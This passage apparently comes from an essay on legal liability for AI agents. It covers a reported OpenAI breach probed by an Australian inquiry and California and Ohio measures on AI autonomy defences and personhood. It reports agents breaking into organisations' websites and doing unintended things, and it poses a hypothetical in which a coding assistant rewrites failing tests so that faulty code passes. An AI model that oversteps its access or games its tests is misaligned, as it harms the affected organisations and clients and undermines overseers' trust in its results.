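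Much of the criticism concerned what people at OpenAI did after the breach. The company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

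Matthias's argument can't excuse that delay, because people decided when to send the email. It is more relevant to the breach itself, which Kwon called accidental. But in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon describes agents as things that people can *use* accidentally, which still makes the company their user. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had done things that nobody intended, so it would be hard to argue that the next such incident was unforeseeable.

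Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That may be good advice, but it puts some of the cost on the organisations that agents break into.

An apology does not settle legal liability either. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. The case has put the government in a stronger position to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

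### The law on AI personhood

California has limited one defence without deciding whether AI systems are agents. Since 1 January 2026, with some exclusions, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) reports that the governor signed the bill in October 2025. A court could accept that a system was a separate agent and still reject the defence.

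A bill in Ohio, HB 469, would go further and deny AI systems legal personhood. According to Realnoe Vremya's *В Огайо предложили запретить признавать искусственный интеллект личностью*, a Russian news report, the bill would bar them from owning property or holding bank accounts, and make the person who owns or developed a system responsible for any harm it does. The bill's sponsor said similar measures in Utah and Missouri had influenced it. The bill had not had its first hearing when the report appeared.

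The Ohio bill also defines AI as "nonsentient", meaning that it can't feel. A legislature can't make that true by law, but the liability rule doesn't depend on whether AI can feel. For example, an owner may have to pay when their dog bites somebody, even though the dog can feel.

Neither measure settles how to divide liability among several people. Suppose the assistant rewrites a program's failing tests, the developer delivers the program, and a fault in it loses a client's orders. If the client sues in California, neither the developer nor the company that trained the assistant can argue in defense that the assistant acted autonomously. A court might still have to decide how much each of them owes. It could ask whether the company rewarded the model for passing tests without checking how it passed them, and why the developer left the test files unlocked when the assistant had edited them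 in one session out of twenty in her own trials.
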